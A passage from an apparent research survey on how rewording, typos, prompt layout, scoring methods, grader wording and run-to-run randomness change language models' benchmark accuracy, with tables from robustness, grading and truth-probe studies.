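These are worst cases, so a typical change has a smaller effect. Averaged over all six kinds of word-level noise, the drop was 3.2 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.5 points for GPT-5. The noise was also heavier than most people's typing errors, since each word had a 50% chance of receiving a typo at the default setting. Claude's worst result came from runs of up to ten spaces scattered through the text, which few users would produce.

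Paraphrasing is the change closest to what Faghih and colleagues tested. No model except GPT-5 lost much more than a point of average accuracy from it, and the two Llama 3.1 models gained roughly two to three points. Answers can still flip between right and wrong in offsetting numbers when the average barely changes, as with GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA.

Every change apart from padding lowered GPT-5's score by at least 3.5 points, even adding an extra space around punctuation marks, which lowered Claude's by only 0.2. Because the loss depends so little on the kind of change, it may have a cause other than the wording, such as a difference between the baseline run and the later runs. The estimate of GPT-5's paraphrase drop is also imprecise, with a 95% interval of 0.7 to 12.4 points when Romanou and colleagues resampled the six benchmarks. They ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning to save computation,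 so the results don't describe the model at its best.

Among the open models, padding lowered accuracy far more than its content would suggest. Adding five quotation marks to each end of the text reduced the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 43.5% to 21.9%. Pairs of changes could do even more harm, lowering the accuracy of Qwen 3 8B on MMLU by up to 45%, and the order of the changes affected the result. Smaller tests on Gemma 3, Mistral and Phi-4-mini found broadly the same pattern for typos and padding.

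Noise can also spoil an answer without affecting the model's comprehension of the question. On HumanEval, a test of writing short computer programs, word-level noise lowered Qwen 3 32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9%. The model often copied the noise into its program, splitting a variable name where the instructions had split it, so the program failed to run. On GSM8K, where the answer is a number, the same noise lowered the model's score by 15 points.

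### How much of the variation comes from wording

The 15 changes accounted for roughly half of the variance in grades in most of the open models, and for more than a quarter in Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. These shares are upper bounds because they include any variation between runs. They also depend on which changes are used, and Romanou and colleagues point out that a harsher set would raise every model's share.

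The share also differed between benchmarks. On TruthfulQA, but not on MMLU or GPQA, most of the variance came from differences between questions, so models tended to get the same questions right and the same ones wrong however the text was changed. This fits the argument in the TruthfulQA paper that a model that has learned a misconception should repeat it under any phrasing. But the finding comes from multiple-choice questions, where the correct answer is always one of the options shown.

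Faghih and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison with free answers and ordinary paraphrases. GPT-4.1's answers to two randomly chosen wordings of a TruthfulQA question received different grades about 10% of the time. By the formulas given earlier, wording accounts for at most about 26% of the variance in right-or-wrong grades. For SimpleQA, the figure is at most about 30%. So for this model, too, most of the variation came from the questions.

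The noise affected some models more than others. Romanou and colleagues ranked their six open models, but not Claude or GPT-5, on each benchmark before and after each change, and the order changed in 63% of cases. Even a single swap between neighbouring models counts as a change of order, so the 63% doesn't mean that the rankings usually changed a lot. Rank correlation, which is 1 when the order stays the same, averaged 0.91 for spaces around punctuation, between 0.84 and 0.89 for the three kinds of paraphrase, and 0.63 for added line breaks.

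### Agents that look things up

Rabanser and colleagues measured the "prompt robustness" of 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026. They define it as an agent's accuracy on reworded instructions divided by its accuracy on the original ones, capped at 1. GPT-4o wrote five rewordings of each task in the style of a hurried user, with abbreviations, typos and sentence fragments. For example, a full question about the population of the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower became "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower? (most recent census)".

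The experiments used two benchmarks, τ-bench and GAIA. In τ-bench, the agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer, such as changing a booking, and the customer keeps up the informal style for the rest of the conversation. GAIA has 165 questions that have short factual answers but require web searches, calculations or reading files. GAIA is more relevant to truthfulness, although it tests finding and combining information more than recalling it.

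Most of the leading models lost very little accuracy on τ-bench when the instructions were reworded, but several dropped markedly on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how much freedom the task allows. An airline agent in τ-bench that slightly misreads a request can still choose only from a few valid actions, whereas a research agent in GAIA that misreads a question may search for the wrong thing and build every later step on that mistake. The latest models were generally somewhat more robust than older ones, but sensitivity to phrasing still varied far more between models than sensitivity to technical faults such as a failed connection.

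The research group publishes scores for individual models on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. GPT-5.5 has a prompt robustness of 1.00 on τ-bench. In an earlier version of the tracker, GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, scored 0.89 at a very high reasoning setting (xhigh), and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from October 2024, scored 0.74.

The trend is encouraging, but Rabanser and colleagues tested only 26 airline tasks, the ones an earlier check had found to be free of errors. Claude 3.5 Haiku solved 11 of the 26 (42.3%) with the original instructions, so a score of 0.74 means it solved about three fewer when the instructions were reworded.

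A score of 1.00 also means only that average accuracy did not fall, so gains on some tasks may have offset losses on others. Some of GPT-5.5's results changed even without rewording. Its outcome consistency was 0.83, where 1 would mean that each task always succeeded or always failed in repeated runs.

### Do larger models give steadier answers?

The six Qwen 3 models are useful for this question because they belong to one family and differ mainly in size. Size is given in billions of parameters (B), the numbers that a model learns in training. Each model can also be run with or without a long stretch of written reasoning before its answer. Faghih and colleagues found these mismatch rates:

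| Qwen 3 model | TruthfulQA: direct answer | TruthfulQA: with reasoning | SimpleQA: direct answer | SimpleQA: with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 21.9% | 20.0% | 9.1% | 28.4% |
| 1.7B | 23.1% | 17.7% | 21.8% | 13.7% |
| 4B | 19.0% | 10.9% | 20.3% | 18.8% |
| 8B | 15.7% | 8.0% | 16.3% | 20.2% |
| 14B | 11.7% | 9.9% | 16.3% | 19.2% |
| 32B | 13.7% | 9.5% | 15.0% | 20.5% |

With direct answers, the larger models were generally steadier on TruthfulQA, though the 32B model was slightly less steady than the 14B one. The improvement was larger on GSM8K, where the mismatch rate fell from 17.7% for the smallest model to 4.1% for the largest. On SimpleQA the smallest model declined 90% of the questions and answered none correctly, which is the only reason it looks the steadiest.

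In Brittlebench, larger Qwen 3 models were slightly less sensitive to word-level noise. The worst drop was 9.3 points for the 4B model, 8.5 for the 8B model and 7.5 for the 32B model. Padding showed no such trend, with drops of 7.2, 16.5 and 5.4 points in the same order. The share of variance due to the changes was similar in large and small open models, so Romanou and colleagues reject the idea that scale alone will solve the problem.

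In both studies, larger models lost fewer right answers or fewer points when the wording changed. Wording's share of the variance can stay high even when fewer answers change, because it is measured relative to the total variance, so the two studies disagree less than they seem to.

### Does reasoning first make answers steadier?

Faghih and colleagues found that reasoning made the Qwen 3 models more accurate and more consistent on average across four benchmarks. Reasoning lowered the mismatch rate in all six models on TruthfulQA and on the mathematics problems, but raised it in four of the six on SimpleQA.

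The contrast makes sense, because a model can work out a sum or notice that a question rests on a popular myth, but it can't deduce who won an obscure award. On SimpleQA, reasoning mostly changed whether a model answered. Qwen 3 14B declined 25% of the questions when answering directly and 60% after reasoning, while its share of right answers fell from 5.0% to 3.2%. The smallest model instead declined far less often after reasoning and gave wrong answers to 61% of the questions in their original wording.

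With reasoning, Qwen 3 32B's strict accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 44.1% to 69.8%, the highest in the study for that benchmark. GPT-4.1 scored 58.5%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the reasoning results cover only 275 questions, versus 388 for Qwen 3 32B's direct answers and 405 for GPT-4.1. If the missing questions were harder than the rest, these figures overstate the benefit of reasoning.

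Rabanser and colleagues also found reasoning models generally more reliable than others in their agent tests. But their overall score combines robustness to rewording with several other qualities, so it doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning on that robustness.

Romanou and colleagues tested a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, with and without step-by-step reasoning on questions with typos, missing function words and extra spaces. This noise lowered accuracy from 92.0% to 89.2% without reasoning and from 93.0% to 90.6% with it, so reasoning reduced the drop only slightly, from 2.8 points to 2.4. Both drops are smaller than those in the main results for the same kinds of noise. This analysis left out questions for which a program could not find an answer in the model's output, and it may have given the large benchmarks more weight.

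Romanou and colleagues also had GPT-5 rate the written reasoning from 0 to 100, ignoring whether the answer was right. Noise lowered the ratings by two to three points, and correct answers tended to have higher-rated reasoning. They conclude that reasoning protects against noise mainly when the noise has not already damaged the reasoning.

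## How much of the measured instability comes from scoring and chance?

The most quoted figure on sensitivity to wording is a swing of 76 percentage points, reported in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023). Sclar, Choi and colleagues gave LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta, the same task in different layouts, changing only details such as colons, spaces, capital letters and the numbering of options.

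It is an extreme case. Across 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, the median gap between the best and worst of ten layouts was 7.5 points, which is still large for a change of punctuation. In one task, sorting passages into four types of stereotype, replacing two colons with spaces raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. Picking labels at random would give about 25%, so a score of 4.3% means that something is biasing either the model's answers or the scoring towards wrong labels.

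### How scoring can go wrong

Sclar and colleagues used two common methods, and both can turn a change of layout into a change of grade.

With scoring by token probability, the model never writes an answer. The tester calculates how probable each permitted option is as the next piece of text, and counts the most probable one as the model's choice. This works badly if the model was about to write something else first. Suppose (the figures are invented) that the right option is B and the model is about to write "Option B":

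| Next word | Template ending in "Answer:" | Template asking for a full phrase |
|---|---|---|
| "Option" | 3% | 97% |
| "A" | 4% | 0.6% |
| "B" | 90% | 0.4% |

The model would choose B under both templates. But the scoring compares only the probabilities of "A" and "B". Under the second template, little probability is left for either, and the scoring records A because its probability is the larger of the two.

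In rigid answer matching, the model writes its own answer and a program checks for the expected answer in a fixed place or form. A program that requires the reply to begin with "Edinburgh" rejects "She died in Edinburgh". Another common program counts the words that the reply shares with the reference answer, so "Fifty years" gets half marks when the reference answer is "50 years".

The scoring method affected how much instability Sclar and colleagues measured in 2023. When they changed a single element of a prompt's layout, accuracy moved by at least five points in 24% of cases with answer matching and in 11% with token probabilities.

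### The argument that sensitivity is an artefact

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from these scoring methods rather than the models. They tested four small open models and three closed ones (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash) on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates for each. They compared the usual scoring with a model grader that saw the question, the reference answer and the tested model's reply.

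On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template when answers were scored by token probabilities, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the model grader, the standard deviation was about half a point.

The rankings of the four open models also became steadier. The next table gives the average rank correlation between templates:

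| Benchmark | Token probabilities | Model grader |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |

With only four models, swapping two adjacent models in the ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8, so the figures are coarse. Even so, GPQA's correlation of 0.50 is far below what a stable ranking would give.

A program can grade as well as a model if it recognises equivalent answers. For the mathematics benchmark MATH, Hua and colleagues used a program that simplifies expressions before comparing them, and the rank correlation was 0.96 whether the program or a model did the grading.

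They also retested Llama-2-7B-Chat, which is closely related to the models that produced the 76-point figure. The standard deviation of its accuracy across templates fell from 14 points to 2, and its average accuracy rose from 37% to 56%, so the old scoring had missed many correct answers. Scoring probably inflated the 2023 results too, though Sclar and colleagues used versions of LLaMA-2 without chat training and put worked examples in the prompts.

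### What better scoring leaves over

Hua and colleagues changed the instructions and layout around the questions but never reworded the questions themselves, so their results don't show that rewording is harmless. For SimpleQA, eleven of the twelve templates put a sentence such as "Showcase your insight by addressing the upcoming question" in front of the original question, and the twelfth added nothing.

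Their own human check also shows that instability survives good scoring. Three students graded the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates, with these results:

| Benchmark | Model | Questions with the same grade in all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 88% |
| ARC-Challenge | Gemma-2 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | Gemma-2 | 80% |
| MATH | GPT-4.1-mini | 68% |
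| NarrativeQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 66% |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemma-2 | 52% |
| All six | | 73% |

When people did the grading, more than a quarter of the questions got a right answer under one template and a wrong one under another, though Hua and colleagues read the 73% as evidence that templates hardly matter. Some of these changes may be noise in the human grades, especially for NarrativeQA, where the students agreed least. Noise doesn't explain the result for GPQA, where the students agreed closely and nearly half the questions changed grade.

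Both findings can be true because gains on some questions can cancel out losses on others. This happened on ARC-Challenge, where Gemma-2's average accuracy moved by about half a point between templates, yet seven of the 50 questions in the human check had mixed grades. It also happened with GPT-4.1 when Faghih and colleagues reworded SimpleQA questions.

The high figure for SimpleQA is less impressive given that GPT-4.1-mini gets most of these questions wrong. At the 15.7% accuracy that Faghih and colleagues measured, it would get only about eight of the 50 questions right under any one template, yet six of the 50 changed grade between templates.

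Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was 0.79 for SimpleQA and ranged from 0.67 to 0.79 across the six benchmarks. It was 0.81 for the combined set, higher than for any single benchmark, because pooling easy and hard benchmarks increases the differences between questions.

Bad scoring can therefore explain much of the large swings in average scores, but not the changes in individual answers. Hua and colleagues ran each template once with greedy decoding, so chance could still have caused a small part of those changes.

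### How steady are the graders?

A language model that replaces a rigid program as the grader also reads a prompt, so its verdicts may depend on how that prompt is worded. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested this with 25 graders, none from OpenAI. Each grader judged every item four times, twice with one set of instructions and twice with a reworded set. Agreement between runs with identical instructions shows how much the verdicts vary by chance, and any further drop in agreement between the two wordings is the effect of rewording.

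One of the four tasks used 250 statements from TruthfulQA. One version of the instructions asked "Is this statement factually correct?" and another "Is the following statement accurate?" These are some of the results:

| Grader | Same verdict, identical instructions | Same verdict, reworded instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.2% | 97.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 95.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 95.2% |
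| Llama 4 Scout | 99.4% | 89.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.8% | 88.8% |
| Magistral Small | 94.4% | 80.4% |

On average, rewording lowered agreement by 5.7 points beyond chance. Because the graders had no reference answer here and had to judge for themselves whether each statement was true, this result also directly measures how wording affects truthfulness, with chance removed. Nobody independently checked that both instructions in each pair require exactly the same judgment, although the published examples look equivalent.

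Rewording caused a larger loss, 18.1 points, when graders had to rate the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5. Much of that loss came from the five-point scale, which leaves more ways for a rating to change. When Bellibatlu and colleagues reduced the ratings to "high" and "low", the loss was 7.4 points.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, found graders much less consistent when they had to pick the better of two replies. He ran two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, 50 times on each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of the runs went against the grader's own majority verdict. Rewording the prompt changed the majority verdict in five of 20 cases.

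These figures come from a severe test. Yagubyan deliberately chose replies of nearly equal quality, so there was often no clear winner. The order of the two replies also varied at random between runs, and his graders tended to favour whichever came first, so order may explain some of the 13.6%. The reworded prompt added step-by-step instructions, so it changed more than the wording. On knowledge tasks, fewer than 5% of the runs went against the majority.

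Grading a factual benchmark is easier because the grader only has to compare a short reply with a reference answer. In the human check by Hua and colleagues, Cohen's kappa between the model grader and the students' majority verdict was 0.98 for SimpleQA but only 0.67 for NarrativeQA, where answers are looser. Replacing the Gemini grader with GPT-4o-mini changed each model's average accuracy on ARC-Challenge by less than one point. But Hua and colleagues did not reword the grader's instructions, so it is still unclear how much that would affect results on factual benchmarks. For short answers, I expect a smaller effect than in *JudgeSense*.

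### The same question twice

A model can also change its answer when the prompt stays the same. Random sampling is one cause, but this happens at temperature zero too. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and the rounding can depend on the hardware and on how many requests the machine processes together. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can decide which one the model picks, and everything after that token may then change.

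*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured these differences on several kinds of chip and found them significant for tokens with probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8 and negligible near 0 or 1. The remaining variation at temperature zero should therefore be concentrated in questions where the model's leading answers have similar probabilities. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, makes the same point and adds that models that reason at length are more susceptible to this variation, because an early difference has longer to grow.

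Estimates of the size of the effect vary widely:

- In *JudgeSense*, where all but one of the graders ran at temperature zero, 14 of the 25 repeated at least 99% of their verdicts on the TruthfulQA statements. The least consistent repeated 85%, partly because it often failed to give a readable verdict.
- For Yagubyan's graders, temperature zero reduced the share of runs against the majority to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.
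- *PromptResponse* (2026) cites work by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs at settings meant to be deterministic.

The last figure is a maximum over five models and eight tasks, so it says little about the typical case.

Temperature zero is not always available, either. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that users can't set the temperature of GPT-5, and Bellibatlu and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 rejected the setting. With such models, repeated runs are the only way to find out how much of the variation is due to chance.

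Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, repeated every question five times for seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They asked the questions both through the API, the channel that software uses to reach a model, and through the chatbot website that ordinary users see. They switched off personalisation and opened a fresh chat for each question. Their measure of repeatability is the chance that two runs of the same question are both right or both wrong. For a selection of TruthfulQA questions, it was:

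| System | API | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Instant | 95.6% | 91.4% |
| GPT 5.4 Thinking | 98.5% | 92.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99.3% | 97.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 98.9% | 98.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Thinking | 97.1% | 98.4% |

On average, two API runs disagreed on 1.7% of these questions. In the study by Faghih and colleagues, the grades for GPT-4.1's answers to two wordings of a TruthfulQA question differed about 10% of the time. That suggests wording matters more than chance on this benchmark, but the comparison is loose because the models differ and GPT-4.1 had to answer in its own words.

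Chance matters much more for obscure facts. On AA-Omniscience, a test of knowledge across many fields with open-ended questions, two API runs gave different results on about 11% of the questions.

Over all nine benchmarks, repeatability was 96.9% through the API and 94.8% through the chatbots. One likely reason for the gap is the system prompt, hidden instructions that a chatbot company places before the user's question. When Wang and colleagues added approximate copies of these prompts to their API requests, repeatability across the five systems they tested this way fell from 97.2% to 95.4%, close to the chatbots' level.

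Accuracy was also 3.4 points lower on average through the chatbots than through the API, and adding the system prompts did not close that gap. GPT 5.3 Instant got 89.0% of the TruthfulQA questions right through the API and 80.3% through the website. Outsiders can't confirm that both channels run the same version of a model, so the cause is uncertain. Whatever the cause, a measurement of sensitivity to wording made through an API may not apply to the chatbot.

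### A design that isolates wording

The remedy is to run every wording of every question several times. A good test would proceed as follows:

1. Write several wordings of each question and keep everything else fixed. Messing requires prompt variants to share the same task, answer format, level of reasoning and method of scoring.
2. Put each wording to the model several times in separate requests, at around the same time, so that an update to the model doesn't look like an effect of wording.
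3. Save the answers and have the grader judge some of them twice, so that a change of verdict on the same text counts as grading noise.
4. Compare the spread between wordings with the spread between runs of one wording.

The fourth step needs a small correction. Even if wording had no effect, the averages for different wordings would differ a little by chance. With $R$ runs per wording, the expected variance of those averages is

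$$\sigma^2_{\text{wording}}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{chance}}}{R}$$

Suppose a model is asked a question in four wordings, five times each, and answers correctly 5, 5, 2 and 4 times. The averages are 1.0, 1.0, 0.4 and 0.8, and their variance is 0.080. The variance between runs of the same wording is 0.125 on average. Dividing that by five gives 0.025, the variance that chance is expected to add to the averages. That leaves 0.055 for wording, so chance accounts for nearly a third of the apparent effect. An estimate from one question is very rough, so a real test would average over hundreds of questions.

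Two runs per wording are the minimum, and they are what *JudgeSense* used.

Repeated runs are an inefficient way to estimate average accuracy. On MMLU, Messing found that using two-thirds of the budget for repeats made the error 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as using it for more questions and prompts. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), which ran 16 models five times on 99 programming problems, concludes that the reason to repeat runs is to measure the sources of variation. It also warns against counting five runs of 99 problems as 495 independent results. Doing so makes the margin of error for claims about new problems about half as wide as it should be.

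The results also depend on the decoding method. If a model gives answer $k$ with probability $p_k$ in one wording and $q_k$ in the other, the change in agreement caused by rewording is

$$\underbrace{\sum_k p_k q_k}_{\text{different wordings}}-\underbrace{\tfrac12\Big(\sum_k p_k^2+\sum_k q_k^2\Big)}_{\text{same wording twice}}=-\tfrac12\sum_k (p_k-q_k)^2$$

In the earlier Redpath example, rewording shifted each city's probability by five percentage points. That shift lowers agreement by only 0.25 points with sampling at temperature 1, but by 100 points with greedy decoding.

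Bellibatlu and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they ran Claude Haiku 4.5 inside an agent program that processed items in batches and gave no control over temperature. On the TruthfulQA statements, agreement between identical runs fell from 100% to 91%, and the measured effect of rewording fell from 4.4 points to 1.0. The grader looked less sensitive to wording even though it had become less reliable. They therefore don't interpret the effect of rewording for any grader that repeats fewer than 90% of its verdicts.

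## Why does wording change the answer, and what makes answers steadier?

Good scoring and repeated runs remove part of the measured instability, but answers still depend on wording to some extent. Researchers have proposed four main explanations:

| Explanation | In the Redpath example | What we should find if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar phrasing | "Life ended in which city" is rare in training text | Accuracy falls as wordings get rarer, and commoner words restore it |
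| Failed retrieval | The model has stored the fact, but this wording does not bring it up | The right answer appears when the tester tries another route to the same fact |
| Near-ties | "Edinburgh" and "London" are almost equally probable | Most flips occur where two answers are close |
| Cues about what the asker wants | "She died in London, didn't she?" | Answers move towards what the user seems to hope for, and neutral rewordings do little |

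More than one of these explanations can be true. An unusual phrase might make "Edinburgh" slightly less probable, which would change the answer only if another city was already almost as probable. Faghih and colleagues suggest that different wordings produce different patterns of activity in a model, and that some of these patterns fail to retrieve the stored fact, but they did not test this.

### Looking for truth inside the model

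Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, asked whether rewording affects only a model's answers or also its internal representation of what is true. As a model reads a text, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations. Earlier research had found that a simple classifier can often tell from these numbers whether a statement is true. The study went as follows:

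1. Haller and colleagues collected true and false statements from four datasets. The easiest, True-False, has simple statements about topics such as cities and animals. For MMLU, OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA, they joined each question to one of its possible answers.
2. They had a model read each statement and recorded the activations at the last token.
3. They trained a small neural network to separate true statements from false ones by their activations, and tested it on statements it had not seen.
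4. They changed the statements and repeated the process with a new classifier for each kind of change. The changes were typos, stray punctuation, negation, translation into French or Spanish, and the word order of the film character Yoda ("Much to learn, you still have").
5. They measured how unfamiliar each version of the dataset was to the model, and fitted a straight line to see how fast the classifier got worse as unfamiliarity increased.

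The measure of unfamiliarity is perplexity. For a text of $N$ tokens $u_1,\dots,u_N$, it is

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(u_i\mid u_1,\dots,u_{i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 10 means that, on average, the model was as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones.

AUC measures the classifier's performance as the chance that it scores a random true statement higher than a random false one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

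Training a new classifier for each change is important to the design. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) tested a classifier for dishonesty that was trained only on TruthfulQA questions in their original wording. Its AUC was almost 1 on those questions but 0.52 to 0.59 on paraphrases, possibly just because it had learned features of the original wording. If a classifier trained on the changed statements also does worse, the difference between true and false has become harder to find in the activations themselves.

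Haller and colleagues also used a simpler linear classifier, and a third method that asks the model whether the statement is correct and reads off the probability of each reply. On the original True-False statements, all three methods had an AUC of at least 0.96 for Llama 3.1 8B. On the other datasets the neural network started lower, at 0.75 or above. These are the slopes for the same model:

| Dataset | Neural network | Linear classifier | Asking the model |
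|---|---|---|---|
| True-False | −0.43 | −0.46 | −0.64 |
| TruthfulQA | −0.46 | −0.42 | −1.25 |
| OpenBookQA | −0.77 | −0.87 | −0.78 |
| MMLU | −1.76 | −1.89 | −1.95 |

All the slopes are negative, so true and false statements became harder to separate as perplexity rose. The sizes of the slopes are hard to interpret. Haller and colleagues call them standardised, but several are below −1, which is impossible for a fully standardised slope with a single predictor.

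Larger models did not have more robust activations. On True-False, the neural network's slope was −0.45 for a 3B Llama model, −0.43 for the 8B model and −1.53 for the 70B model. Asking the model instead gave slopes that became shallower with size, at −0.71, −0.64 and −0.37. The 70B model's steep slope may be partly an artefact. If typos raise a large model's perplexity less, the same loss of AUC occurs over a smaller range of perplexity, which makes the line steeper.

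Haller and colleagues also looked at only the MMLU questions that Llama 3.1 8B answers correctly. The AUC was higher for these questions, but it fell at least as fast. The neural network's slope was −0.67, compared with −0.53 for all questions. These slopes must be on a different scale from the table, where the MMLU slope is −1.76. A correct benchmark answer is therefore not evidence that the representation behind it is robust. Whether a fragile representation means that knowledge is missing is a separate question.

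Google's Gemma 3 4B, one of the ten open models they tested, showed no clear decline. The neural network's slope was −0.07 on True-False and +0.29 on MMLU, each with a standard error as large as the slope. They tested no closed models and none with more than 70 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for today's leading models.

### Is unfamiliarity the cause?

With typos, stray punctuation and Yoda's word order, the classifier's performance fell roughly in line with the rise in perplexity. But inserting a punctuation mark every five characters makes a sentence both harder to predict and harder to read, so the higher perplexity might not be what causes the drop.

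Other results in the study suggest that perplexity is not the whole cause. Translation lowered the AUC without measurably raising perplexity. Topics that were more familiar to begin with were not more robust either. High-school world history had an average perplexity of 8.5 and a slope of −2.04, while sociology had a perplexity of 16.0 and a slope of only −0.57. However, the history items were also about ten times as long, averaging 238 words, which may explain the difference.

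Part of the decline may come from the choice of layer. Haller and colleagues chose the best layer for the original statements and kept it for the changed ones. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) shows that classifiers trained on simple facts in layers 4 to 10 of a model systematically got negated statements backwards, while those in the middle layers handled them well. A typo might likewise shift the useful information to another layer without destroying it.

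A more basic worry is that such classifiers recognise phrases typical of true and false statements rather than truth. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested this by trying to predict truth from word patterns alone in datasets from earlier research. These predictions were close to chance on most of the datasets, so the worry seems largely unfounded.

The biggest gap is that Haller and colleagues did not test ordinary paraphrases. They explain that it is hard to automate rewordings that are unusual enough and still keep the meaning. Their results therefore apply more to typos and translation than to changes like replacing "die" with "pass away".

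Other researchers have looked for a link between perplexity and the accuracy of a model's answers. *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation* (2022) hypothesized that prompts with lower perplexity work better on average. *Monotonic Paraphrasing Improves Generalization of Language Model Prompting* (2024) found a strong correlation between lower perplexity and better results on most tasks, but not on sorting news articles by subject. *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level* (2025) found that typos raised the perplexity of questions and model-written rewordings lowered it. Since both could make the answers worse, the paper concludes that unnatural wording did not explain the decline.

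A better test is to change the familiarity on purpose and keep the meaning fixed. Lu, Z.L. and colleagues (2026), in *Adam's Law*, had GPT-4o-mini write twenty paraphrases of each GSM8K mathematics problem, ten in common words and ten in rare ones. They kept the versions with the most and least frequent words, and discarded a problem unless three annotators all agreed that both had the same meaning as the original. That left 738 pairs:

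| Model | Rare words | Common words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.7% | 68.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.6% | 71.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.5% | 88.8% |

Lu and colleagues also report that the models never failed a problem in common words that they had solved in rare ones. This is good evidence that word choice matters, with two reservations. First, the scores are surprisingly low, given that the much weaker Llama 3 8B solved 77.8% of GSM8K problems in tests by Faghih and colleagues, so the prompt or the scoring may be partly responsible. Second, mathematics problems test whether a model understands the text, not whether it can recall a fact.

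Familiar wording can also make a wrong answer more attractive. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) reworded only the wrong options in multiple-choice questions, and accuracy on a set of easy science questions fell by 12% to 13% in models of three sizes. A likely reason is that the paraphrased options were closer to the way models write.

Differences in familiarity therefore seem to be one cause of unstable answers, but they don't explain the SimpleQA results very well. Model-written paraphrases tend to be easy for models to predict, so they should mostly have helped, but GPT-4.1 lost about as many right answers as it gained.

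### Stored facts that a question fails to bring up

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To find out whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article's text up to that fact, then either had it continue the text or asked it about the fact. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro reproduced 95% to 98% of the facts this way, though the surrounding text may have helped them guess.

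They then asked about each fact without the article, in two wordings and in both directions. For example, they asked where the band Oasis played its first gig, and which band played its first gig at that club. To pass on a fact, a model had to answer each of the four questions correctly more than half the time. Without reasoning first, the leading models failed on about a quarter to a third of the facts.

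Failed retrieval is therefore common, but Calderon and colleagues do not attribute it to wording. In 104 statistical tests, they compared questions close to Wikipedia's text with more natural rewordings and found no significant difference. The obscurity of the fact mattered much more. Gemini 3 Pro could recall 84.6% of its stored facts from popular pages and 63.3% of those from rarely visited ones.

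These tests compared the distribution of scores across all facts, so they miss changes that cancel out, as average accuracy does. The result rules out a large general advantage for Wikipedia's phrasing, but scores for individual facts could still depend on how someone asks.

In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained three small models by rewarding correct answers, then tested them on facts that did not occur in the training questions. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 30% to 46%. The untrained models could usually produce the same answers within 256 tries, so the training seems to have made stored facts easier to recall, although some of those answers could have been lucky guesses. The results show that a model can answer wrongly even when it has stored the fact, but the study didn't test whether rewording the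 question would help the model recall it.

### Near-ties and cues

The best evidence on near-ties comes from medicine. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, asked Google's MedGemma 4B yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. They measured how strongly the model favoured "yes" by the margin

$$m=\log p(\text{Yes})-\log p(\text{No})$$

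An answer flips when rewording changes the sign of the margin $m$. In the test, rewording moved $m$ by 1.63 on average. A shift of that size can reverse an answer only if the model originally gave that answer less than about 84% of the probability shared between "yes" and "no".

Only 0.16% of the question pairs in the standard test set flipped. For the main evaluation, the researchers looked for pairs with margins close to zero, and the flip rate was 14.6% on 158 questions with known answers. Those questions probably all came from the selected pairs. If so, flips were far more common when the margin was close to zero.

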